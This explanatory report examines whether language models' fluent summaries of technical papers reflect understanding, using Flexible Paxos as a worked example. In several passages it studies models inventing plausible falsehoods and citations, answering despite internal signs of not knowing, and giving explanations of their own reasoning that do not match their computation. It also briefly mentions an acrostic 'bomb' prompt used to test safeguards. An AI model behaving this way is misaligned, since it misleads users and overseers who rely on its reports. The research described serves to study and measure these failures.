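# Language models' summaries of technical papers: telling fluent text from understanding

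## What a summary requires and what understanding adds

A large language model is a computer program that takes a question, an instruction or a document and produces words that plausibly come next. Current models do this well enough to converse, write software and summarise a scientific paper in the manner of someone who works in the field. Researchers increasingly use them for literature reviews, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. People who ask for a summary usually plan to use it, for example to cite the result or build on it, so they have to judge whether the model followed the paper's argument or only reproduced its vocabulary and conclusions.

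Good prose used to help readers judge whether a writer understood the subject. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall that Descartes considered the apt use of words in endlessly varied circumstances the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that Alan Turing proposed to compare machines with people through written conversation. The reliability of this sign mattered little while no machine could keep up such a conversation, but language models now write long, new and fitting text on almost any subject. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for readers' perception of a mind behind such text, which resembles seeing faces in clouds. The impression may still be correct in a given case, but the text alone can't show that it is.

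### How a language model produces text

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each input token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. An eighty-word summary takes roughly a hundred rounds.

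Training sets the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that the arithmetic depends on. Developers first run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights a little at a time to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model that predicts the next line of a physics paper well has learned a good deal about how physicists write and probably some physics, but training rewards a correct prediction equally whichever knowledge produced it. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of task in a phase called post-training. Efforts to improve capabilities increasingly concentrate on this phase, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

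A model writes an answer using its weights and its context window, which is the text it can take into account at that moment. The window holds the user's request, the paper if the user has supplied it, and whatever the model has written so far. A paper in the window is available word for word. If a paper appeared only in the training data, the model has to rely on what remains of it in the weights, mixed with other writing on the subject. A summary can draw on both the window and the weights, and its sentences don't show which source each came from.

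Many language models now write intermediate steps, called reasoning text or chain of thought, before they answer. In these steps, they may try an approach, check it and abandon it. A model trained to do this is called a reasoning model. One pass through a model's layers allows only a limited amount of computation, but each written step goes back into the context window, where later passes can use it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that the same model, with the same weights, can therefore handle more cases when it can write out intermediate steps than when it must answer at once.

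### Five computers and a sample summary

*Flexible Paxos* (Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman, 2016), a short computer science paper, illustrates the difference between summarising and understanding. It relaxes one rule in a well-known method for keeping copies of data in agreement.

Suppose five computers hold copies of the same record, so that the record survives if some of them fail. One computer, the leader, sends each write to the others, and the write becomes final once enough computers have accepted it. If the leader fails, another computer takes over, but it must first collect replies from enough of the five to find out what the old leader had written. In the familiar scheme of Paxos, an algorithm by Leslie Lamport that underlies many production systems, "enough" means a majority in both cases, or three of the five computers. Any two groups of three share at least one computer.

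Howard and colleagues observed that Lamport's proof of safety does not need all of that overlap. Two write groups can do without a common member, and so can two leader groups. What matters is that every write group shares a member with every leader group. If any computers may form a group, and N is the number of computers, Q1 a leader group and Q2 a write group, the condition is

|Q1| + |Q2| > N.

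So a system of five computers can require 2 of them for a write and 4 for a change of leader, because 2 + 4 is more than 5. The paper's own example has ten computers and requires 3 for a write and 8 for a change of leader.

The shared computer protects the record in two ways. Suppose A and B have accepted a write and a new leader then collects four replies. Only three computers lie outside the pair, so at least one reply comes from A or B and reports the write, which the new leader has to keep. If instead the new leader collects its replies while the old leader's write is still on its way, each computer that replies also promises to refuse the old leader's requests from then on. After four promises, only one computer would still accept the write, which needs two. If a change of leader took just three computers, C, D and E could install a leader that had no record of what A and B had accepted,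 and that leader might replace it with a different value.

Howard and colleagues note a drawback of the smaller write group. With write groups of two out of five computers, the system cannot elect a new leader once two have failed, whereas the majority scheme still can. An existing leader can keep writing. The researchers consider this a good trade-off in many systems because writes are far more frequent than changes of leader.

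Here is a summary of the paper, written for illustration and not taken from any model:

> Flexible Paxos shows that the quorum requirements of Paxos, a widely deployed consensus algorithm, are stricter than safety requires. It treats replication and leader election separately, so a five-replica system can commit writes with two acknowledgements if it uses a larger quorum of four when leadership changes. This lowers latency and raises throughput in steady state, and it lets system designers trade performance against fault tolerance.

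(A "quorum" is a group large enough to act, and a "replica" is one of the computers with a copy.) Each sentence in the summary is true, and the numbers are right, but the overlap rule is missing. Without it, a reader can't tell why 2 goes with 4, or whether 2 and 3 would also work. The rule is short enough to include. *Relaxed Paxos* (Howard and Mortier, 2022), a later paper that weakens the requirement further, states it in one sentence: the group that installs a leader must share a member with the write groups of all previous rounds.

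### The abilities that make up understanding

"Understanding" here means being able to restate an argument, apply it, work out what would change if an assumption changed, and find an error in it. In the example of the five computers, restating the argument means giving the overlap rule and the reason for it. Applying it means working out a case outside the paper, such as that with seven computers and write groups of three, a change of leader needs five. An assumption changes if an operator adds a sixth computer and leaves the groups at two and four. The group sizes then no longer add up to more than the total, so a new leader could consult four computers and miss both of those that accepted a write. An engineer might also propose groups of two for writes and three for changes of leader, because three out of five is a majority. Three is a majority, but the design is unsafe, and finding the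 error requires the overlap rule.

The sample summary is evidence of restating at most, and only of part of it. A model that could do nothing more could have written the same summary. Adding the overlap rule would make the summary much better but add little evidence of understanding, because the rule is in the paper's abstract and a model with the paper in its context window can reproduce it nearly word for word.

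Several philosophers make a similar distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). They hold that a person who understands can do things that a person who merely accepts a statement cannot. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect another. In Alison Hills's example, someone accepts on another person's word that giving to charity is right *because* we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two halves connect. That person lacks "cognitive control", roughly the ability to draw inferences from the connection. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object that ordinary knowledge also takes abilities, so abilities don't set understanding apart. This report does not need to answer their objection, which concerns how understanding differs from knowledge,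 because Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities.

Even when a person wrote it, a good summary may be only weak evidence of the other abilities. In *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, Davies (2019) asked mathematics students to summarise a proof in 40 words or fewer, with the proof in front of them, and had mathematicians rank the summaries by comparing them in pairs. The students also took a multiple-choice comprehension test on the same proof. Among 143 students who read a proof that the numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, the correlation between the two scores was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among 82 who read a proof that there are infinitely many primes, it was 0.23, which was not statistically significant after Davies corrected for multiple comparisons. Both correlations are weak, though noise in the tests probably lowered them. The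 first group averaged 4.2 out of 12 on the comprehension test, where blind guessing would give 3.

In 27 per cent of the summaries of the primes proof, the argument ended in a different contradiction from the one on the page, and the judges did not mark these summaries down. Davies suggests one possible explanation, that the students drifted towards a more familiar version of the proof they remembered from elsewhere. Expert judges do look for the mechanism of an argument, though. In *Comparative judgement, proof summaries and proof comprehension*, Davies, Alcock and Jones (2020) found that high-scoring summaries referred to a proof's logical structure and to how it reached its contradiction. In *Flexible Paxos* the mechanism is the overlap rule, so the sample summary would presumably have scored badly with a judge who had read the paper.

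### Why the inference is less safe for models

When a student explains a method correctly and answers a question or two about it, a teacher will usually presume that the student can also use it. Queloz and Beckmann defend this presumption for people. In people, the abilities to carry out a task, explain it, predict its results, diagnose errors in it and reason about what would happen if conditions were different go together, imperfectly but noticeably. One reason is that people normally act on the same principles they cite in their explanations. Going by Davies's figures, a forty-word summary seems to show only a little of this ability, so the teacher has reason to ask the student a question but can still keep the presumption.

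Queloz and Beckmann think it is risky to presume that a language model that explains a task correctly can also carry it out. They compare a model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, while others count how often a name comes up. Nobody presides, but the jury ends by delivering a single verdict. A model's layers likewise contain many mechanisms of uneven quality working side by side. The mechanisms that produce an explanation may be separate from those that carry out the task, so a correct explanation is weak evidence that the model will do the task correctly.

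A wrong verdict also doesn't prove that the jury had no expert, since the other jurors may have outvoted her or time may have run out. Similarly, a model that misses one question about the overlap rule may still contain what it needs to answer it, and may do so when it has room to write out its reasoning.

Most of the evidence for this account comes from studies of circuits inside models much smaller than the leading ones. It shows that a model can have one of these abilities without the other. How often this happens in current models still has to be measured, and "unsafe" does not mean "usually wrong".

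### Three positions on whether models understand

Queloz and Beckmann sort the wider debate into three camps. Anthropomorphisers apply words like "understand" to models without reservation. Deflationists think models should be described only in mathematical or statistical terms, such as matrix multiplication, correlations or pattern-matching. Indifferentists think the question doesn't matter because only the quality of the output counts. People act on this last view more often than they defend it in print.

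Queloz and Beckmann argue against the last two that anyone deciding whether to trust an output will end up asking some version of the question. In their example, a model proposes a diagnosis to a doctor who is puzzled by a case. She cannot just ignore where the diagnosis came from. The mathematical description does not help her, since it fits a brilliant diagnosis and a ludicrous one equally well. She might distinguish pattern-matching that tracks how the disease works from pattern-matching on surface features, but that restates the distinction between understanding and parroting. She might turn to the model's track record. A model can score 95 per cent on a benchmark by using shortcuts that fail on an unusual case, so she needs its record on *similar* cases. But which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, which she was trying to find out. If she looks at the process behind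 the output instead, she will ask whether it responds to the factors that make a difference, or whether it holds up in new cases. Philosophers list these same things when they say what understanding is.

A model's good record of summarizing papers about Paxos is a reason to trust its summary of a new one only if the new paper resembles the others in the respects that matter. But the reader is reading the summary to learn how the new paper differs from them.

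An indifferentist can reply that checking is better than speculating. A computer-verified proof is correct whatever produced it, and a reader who checks the condition on group sizes in *Flexible Paxos* can confirm within a minute that 2 and 4 are safe. This seems right for the parts that someone checks, but it gives no guidance on the rest, and people often want a summary because they do not intend to read the paper.

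The deflationist can concede that the doctor needs finer distinctions and still avoid the word "understanding". Freire and colleagues argue for describing a system's demonstrated capacities one by one, for example, that the model found the right group size for seven computers and missed the flaw in the 2-and-3 proposal. Queloz and Beckmann would reply that this brings back understanding under another name. But the ordinary word also implies that these capacities come together, an assumption Queloz and Beckmann themselves want to drop for models. The remaining disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, and someone judging a summary can use either set of terms.

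People who hold that models understand can cite research on the models' internal workings. In an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that these findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate. They describe models that form concepts, connect them into facts about the world and, in some cases, replace memorised facts with a compact general procedure. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that no finite system can store the answer to every possible sum, so one that answers correctly without limit must contain a method. This argument is sound for arithmetic, where it assumes correct answers over an unlimited range, but it is uncertain whether a model that summarises a new paper correctly can also correctly answer questions that go beyond the summary.

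This camp can also object that human minds are patchworks. People who are sure they understand a familiar mechanism often discover large gaps in their understanding when they try to explain it. Queloz and Beckmann grant the point but reply that, in practice, the abilities have come to occur together reliably enough in people, through internal coordination, outside support or both, and that this has not yet happened to the same extent in models. That difference may narrow, because reasoning text already improves the coordination in models, and models now prove theorems that had long been open.

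For that reason, Queloz and Beckmann tie any claim of understanding to a task, a range of cases and the conditions of use, including how much reasoning text the model could write. The best evidence would come from inside the model. Without access to it, they would test the model's behaviour by trying unfamiliar cases, changing the wording in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, and changing the substance in ways that should. They regard behaviour as a hint, not as proof. In the example with five computers, calling the leader a coordinator should leave the answer at four, and cutting the write group from two to one should change it to five.

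## How a model can write a fluent summary without following the argument

Researchers state a paper's main result in the abstract and introduction, and usually again at the end. A model with the paper in its context window can find these statements, shorten them and combine them. Choosing the sentences that matter and rewording them without changing their meaning takes some skill, but it takes little inference because the paper already states its conclusions.

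### Which parts of a document summaries draw on

*ARC* (2025) traced where the content of model summaries came from by matching them to the source sentences that shared the most words with them. The models drew disproportionately on the beginning and end of the documents. This U-shaped pattern was clearest for Canadian court cases, where human summaries did not show it, but for a set of scientific papers, human summaries drew on much the same places as the models did.

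Drawing mostly on the beginning and end of a scientific paper isn't necessarily a fault, because the main claims are there and a model that takes them from there will usually get them right. But the argument for those claims is mostly in the middle, in the proof or the description of the method. A court judgment may also have its decisive reasoning in the middle, and the result for court cases suggests that models can miss material there. We can only guess whether they miss the steps of a proof in the same way, because judgments and proofs are very different texts.

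Models also seem to favour the openings of sections within a paper. *Enhancing Abstractive Summarization of Scientific Papers Using Structure Information* (2025) compared several models' summaries of one medical paper and found that they tended to take sentences from these openings. GPT-4 drew on the whole paper, but its summary did not consistently match the paper's own abstract. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured the start of the input only mildly, while other models did so substantially, especially when the summary had to be extremely short.

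Shared wording shows where a summary's sentences came from, but not what else the model processed. A model that followed a proof closely might still borrow the abstract's phrasing, as people do. These models are also at least a generation older than those of late 2026.

### The form of a technical summary

Technical summaries usually name a problem, describe a method, report a result and explain its significance, all in the vocabulary of the field. A model's training data contain an enormous number of abstracts that follow this pattern, so the model can reproduce it for almost any paper. The last sentence of the sample summary of *Flexible Paxos* mentions latency, throughput and a trade-off between performance and fault tolerance. It sounds expert, but it would fit many other papers on replicated data and contains almost no information about how the method works.

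There is a statistical reason to expect models to get the form right more reliably than the content. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse the confident, plausible falsehoods that the field calls hallucinations. They start from a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the model sorts a certain kind of statement badly, it will also generate errors of that kind. For a model fresh from pretraining, they prove that

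error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training data at that threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

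Spelling and grammar follow recurring patterns, so a model learns them and seldom gets them wrong. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which appear often. The conventions of a scientific abstract are much more like grammar than like a birthday. The theorem doesn't deal with abstracts specifically, but it would explain why a model can master their form and still be unreliable on details that occur only once.

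### Drift towards the typical

When a paper first appears, a model's training data has little or nothing about how it differs from the familiar work it builds on. Most descriptions of Paxos in the training data presumably give the majority rule, so a model that summarises *Flexible Paxos* from memory is likely to write "majority" where the paper departs from that rule.

Supplying the paper helps a great deal, but what the model learned in training can still override the text. Among the mechanisms that Queloz and Beckmann compare to jurors, one may retrieve stored knowledge while another copies from the paper. If the paper uses an unusual method, the summary includes it when copying prevails, but when stored knowledge prevails, the summary describes a more familiar method just as fluently.

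MIT's *Lec 2*, a set of course notes from August 2026, warns students that models generate likely text, so an unsteered summary drifts towards what is typical of its sources. A model summarises a famous paper from its reputation and repeats an obscure one's abstract, and in neither case does it relate the paper to similar work. The notes add that an engineering paper's central claim is its difference from earlier work, which a summary of a single document can easily leave out even when every sentence is true. This is a teacher's argument rather than a measured result, though it fits how models generate text.

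A model's tendency to produce plausible text is easiest to see when it has no document to copy from. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT produced "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek produced "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". All three models were wrong, but both of these titles would suit a dissertation in Kalai's field, as one would expect if the models had learned about the field but not the actual title.

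*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) measured a related kind of drift by comparing 4,300 model summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. Across all the summaries, the odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice those for the original abstracts. A summary overgeneralises when, for example, it turns a finding about particular patients into a finding about patients in general. Broad wording is also more usual, so drift towards the typical could explain the result, but so could a habit of simplifying for the reader. The comparison also does not measure how often a model replaces an unusual method with the familiar one. The nearest evidence for that comes from Davies's students, some of whom replaced the contradiction in a proof with a different one.

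### When training and grading reward a guess

A model that hasn't followed an argument can say so, but models often write something plausible instead. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to how developers score them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing is the better choice at any chance above zero. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

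If a wrong answer loses L points and the model is right with probability p, a guess scores p − (1 − p)L points on average. That is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), so with a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

The scoring can affect which model looks best. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument in *Nature*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, in which the model generated two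 answers and declined if they disagreed. For GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. But it raised the model's score from 0.05 to 0.28 when a point was taken off for each error.

These tests use short questions with a single correct answer. In a summary, the equivalent of "I don't know" would be a sentence such as "the abstract gives a condition on group sizes, but I cannot explain why it is sufficient". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to longer text. In post-training, developers often use human ratings to decide which of a model's answers to reinforce, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Language models used as graders tend to favour longer answers and can miss subtle factual errors. Either kind of grader could well prefer a fluent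 sentence to the frank one about group sizes. This seems plausible, but it is an inference from how people and models grade answers in general.

The framework also covers false statements better than omissions. Kalai and colleagues count a long response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a summary that leaves out the overlap rule but says nothing false would not count as an error.

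Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that models hallucinate because they work by completing patterns, and that better incentives can't correct this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A small test in the blog post *Paper close reading* supports OpenAI's view. It gave newer models an example question from the OpenAI paper, which asks for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its co-authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined to give a date. DeepSeek's chat model invented one three times in a row, but declined when the prompt offered that option. However, it is probably easier for a model to recognise that it doesn't know a date than that it has misread a proof.

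The same post points out that many errors aren't guesses under uncertainty. In its example, a chatbot correctly reduces x² + 2x − 1 = 0 to (x + 1)² = 2, then writes x = 1 ± √2 instead of −1 ± √2. For technical papers, slips like this matter more than forgotten facts such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge errors that come from a model's poor fit to a task, such as miscounting the letters in a word, but their argument about scoring doesn't explain them. The post also covers the case where the grader doesn't know the answer. A rater who hasn't followed a paper can't mark down a plausible but wrong account of it, so training could reinforce such accounts even where the model could have done better.

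There is still little direct evidence that rewards cause the behaviour. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, some only pretrained and others at various stages of post-training. Invented citations rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it. Asking for sources also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained versions. But post-training did not have its largest effect where the incentive to invent was strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted it would. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they didn't have. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

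A model may answer a question even when its internal activity contains a usable signal that it should decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models. Just before the first word of an answer, they compared each model's strongest tendency to begin a real answer with its strongest tendency to begin something like "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average score of 0.81, where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. Parts of the earlier layers strengthened the tendency to answer, and parts of the later layers weakened it, but often not enough. A small program trained on the activity of these parts decided correctly whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

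Two of the three question sets in that study resemble reading a paper, since they supply passages that lack the needed information. The models had between 3 and 14 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. Given this finding, it is risky to take a confident explanation in a summary as evidence that nothing inside the model contradicted it.

### What researchers have seen inside a model

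The most detailed study of these internal workings is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", components that tend to become active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number that ends in 5. For a given prompt, they graphed which features drove which others. They then suppressed or strengthened those features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as they had predicted from the graph.

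When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other found the last digit from a stored fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. The graph of its computation showed no such procedure. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the explanation didn't match the computation because the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

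The model's method of addition was general and worked in unfamiliar contexts. The same last-digit feature became active when the model had to predict the end time of an observation in a table of astronomical measurements, and when it had to predict the year of publication in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as it should. But the model's explanation described a different, textbook method, so a reader who saw only the explanation would have learned little about the method the model used or how widely it worked.

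In another case, the model used both a sound route and a shortcut. The researchers gave it the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it continued with Austin. The graph contained a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as well as a direct association between Dallas and Austin. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. It must therefore have been using the intermediate step, though someone who saw only the answer could not have known whether it came from that step or the shortcut.

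A medical example provides the strongest evidence against a purely superficial account. A model was given the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and was asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Preeclampsia was not mentioned in the prompt, but features for it became active, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. Those features then activated others for further symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis. Features for rival diagnoses, such as gallbladder and bile duct disorders, were active at the same time.

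Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for its symptoms became less active, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which would point to the bile-duct disorders. One would expect this result if the model had inferred a disease from the symptoms and used it to choose the question. A stock phrase triggered by the words of the prompt would not have depended on an unnamed disease. However, the symptoms were textbook ones. In a less clear-cut case, where the model proposed asking about chest pain, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it was weighing one diagnosis against another.

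The model could also produce a correct word without first representing what the word meant. To test its safeguards, the researchers asked it to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and tell them how to make one. Separate mechanisms supplied the letters, and the graph didn't show the model combining them into the concept of a bomb before it wrote the word. It recognised what it was being asked only after it had begun to answer, and then it stopped. When it wrote rhyming verse, by contrast, it had often chosen the last word of a line before it began the line, so producing text one token at a time doesn't rule out planning ahead.

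When a user asks this model a question, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar people or subjects suppress them. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's contributors, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it gave a famous paper that he did not write. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model lacked the information. Familiarity with Paxos could conceivably suppress them in the same way when a model summarises a paper on a new variant, but no one has shown that this happens.

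These cases are all selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their copy of the model is imperfect. None of the cases involves a summary of a technical paper. They show that one model can reason through real intermediate steps, take shortcuts, and give explanations that don't match how it reached its answer, but they don't show how a model produced any particular summary.

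### Why a long argument is harder than a summary

Most statements in a summary stand more or less on their own. If a model gets one of six wrong, the other five may still be right, and the summary will look largely sound. The steps of an argument depend on one another, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and the conclusion needs every step. The probability that all n steps are right is

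0.95ⁿ.

If a model has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each step of an argument right, its chance of getting every step right is about 60 per cent for 10 steps and about 36 per cent for 20. A model can summarise a paper without working through the steps, because the paper states the conclusion. It has to work through them when someone asks what would follow from a different assumption.

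The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally difficult and that the model never corrects itself. In practice, errors probably cluster. A model that makes no mistakes on half of all papers and gets 10 per cent of steps wrong on the other half still averages 95 per cent per step, but it gets all 20 steps right about 56 per cent of the time, rather than the 36 per cent the formula gives. Someone reading a single summary also does not know which half the paper belongs to.

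Self-correction makes an even larger difference. If a model repairs half of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 97.5 per cent, and all 20 steps are correct about 60 per cent of the time. If it repairs four errors in five, that rises to about 82 per cent. Reasoning models can correct themselves in their reasoning text. In a small example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, checked each letter and arrived at 1. Models that prove long-open theorems must get through far more than 20 dependent steps, so the calculation doesn't set an upper limit on what models can do.

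Checking works less well when whatever caused the error also affects the check. If a model has mistakenly described a familiar method instead of the paper's, the familiar method may still look right on a second reading.

More reasoning text isn't always better. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) interrupted open reasoning models on mathematics problems after a tenth of the reasoning text, then either let them continue freely or forced them to answer at once. For one model with 32 billion weights, free continuation reliably reached the right answer on 70 per cent of the problems, while forced answers were right on only 34 per cent. On the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, all eight free continuations gave the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50.

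Wang and Zhu conclude that the model "knows" the answer before it can state it. That seems too strong, since a free continuation also lets the model work the answer out. But the comparison shows that a wrong answer given early is poor evidence that the model couldn't have followed the argument. They also found that later reasoning sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Stopping the reasoning early and taking the answer that several continuations agreed on raised the same model's accuracy from 82 to 86 per cent.

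The models had to solve these problems. Writing a summary doesn't require the same work, and a reasoning model may use its intermediate steps to choose and arrange the paper's claims without working through the proof.

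## How often models describe ideas correctly and then fail to use them

No study seems to have collected good model summaries of technical papers and counted how often the same model then fails questions about the argument. Some researchers have instead asked a model to define a concept or state a fact, then tested whether the model could use it. Others have asked questions about whole papers without asking for a summary first. The published error rates run from zero to more than 99 per cent, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose and scored the questions.

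### Defining a concept and then using it

An exam contains only a few of the questions that could be asked about a subject, but teachers trust it because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one good question exposes it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask whether exams deserve the same trust when language models take them.

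They call a sufficient set of exam questions a keystone. An interpretation f of a concept sorts every possible definition or example into valid (1) and invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone S is then a minimal set of questions such that

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A keystone is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A model's correct answers show the same understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model answers the keystone correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In one of their examples, GPT-4o explained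 the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, but the lines it wrote for that scheme didn't rhyme. When asked whether they rhymed, it answered correctly that they didn't.

The main experiment covered seven models released in 2024 and early 2025 and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, generate new examples under extra conditions, and edit examples so that they fitted or stopped fitting. The potemkin rate, which is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong when it had defined the concept correctly, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

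The 0.55 for classification is twice the models' actual error rate, which was about 28 per cent. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 1 represent guessing. They did not scale the other two figures, so the models did get about 40 per cent of the generating and editing tasks wrong. The detailed results support this reading. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a rate of 1.00 for generating game theory examples, with a standard error of zero, which is consistent with failing every time. If 1.00 were a doubled figure, the model would have failed half the time, and the standard error could not be zero.

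Averaging the seven models' rates within each subject, with the doubling removed, gives these shares of wrong answers:

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models were fairly good at recognising a concept and very bad at constructing an example of it. But the construction prompts added conditions, such as requiring a payoff table with no repeated numbers or one with exactly three Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can gain without another losing). A model could therefore fail through an arithmetic error or a missed condition even if it understood Pareto optimality. The sample was also small, with each model making one attempt at each of nine game theory concepts.

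The psychology figures have a different weakness. For classification, the models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judged whether each writer showed a given bias. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, but experts could reasonably disagree about a writer's biases when they have only one post to go on. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, got 41 per cent of these judgements wrong but only 9 per cent of the game theory classifications, where the answer can be calculated.

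### Doubts about the potemkin rate

The study's largest gap is that nobody measured how people do on the same tasks. It therefore shows that these models often failed to use concepts they had defined, but not how much more often than people do. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can use it, and they show a selection of model errors that such a person would not make. But students memorise definitions they can't apply, and plenty of people can give good examples of a concept they couldn't define. Among Davies's mathematics students, how well they summarised a proof was only weakly related to how well they understood it. People who had just defined Pareto optimality might also struggle to build a table with exactly three Pareto-optimal outcomes.

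One correct definition may also be too little evidence that a model understands an idea. The researchers therefore simulated a longer exam, which added several correct classifications to the definition, and checked whether models that passed it could answer ten further questions. Passing the longer exam improved the results only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, because a model that answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently, will manage it only about 35 per cent of the time.

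Another of their tests compares each model with itself, so it needs no human comparison. Each of nine models wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept and, in a separate query, judged whether its own text fitted the concept. If the two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. Without the doubling, the models contradicted themselves in 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32 per cent, and on game theory Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with itself no more often than chance. This fits Queloz and Beckmann's picture, in which models use separate mechanisms to explain a task and to carry it out.

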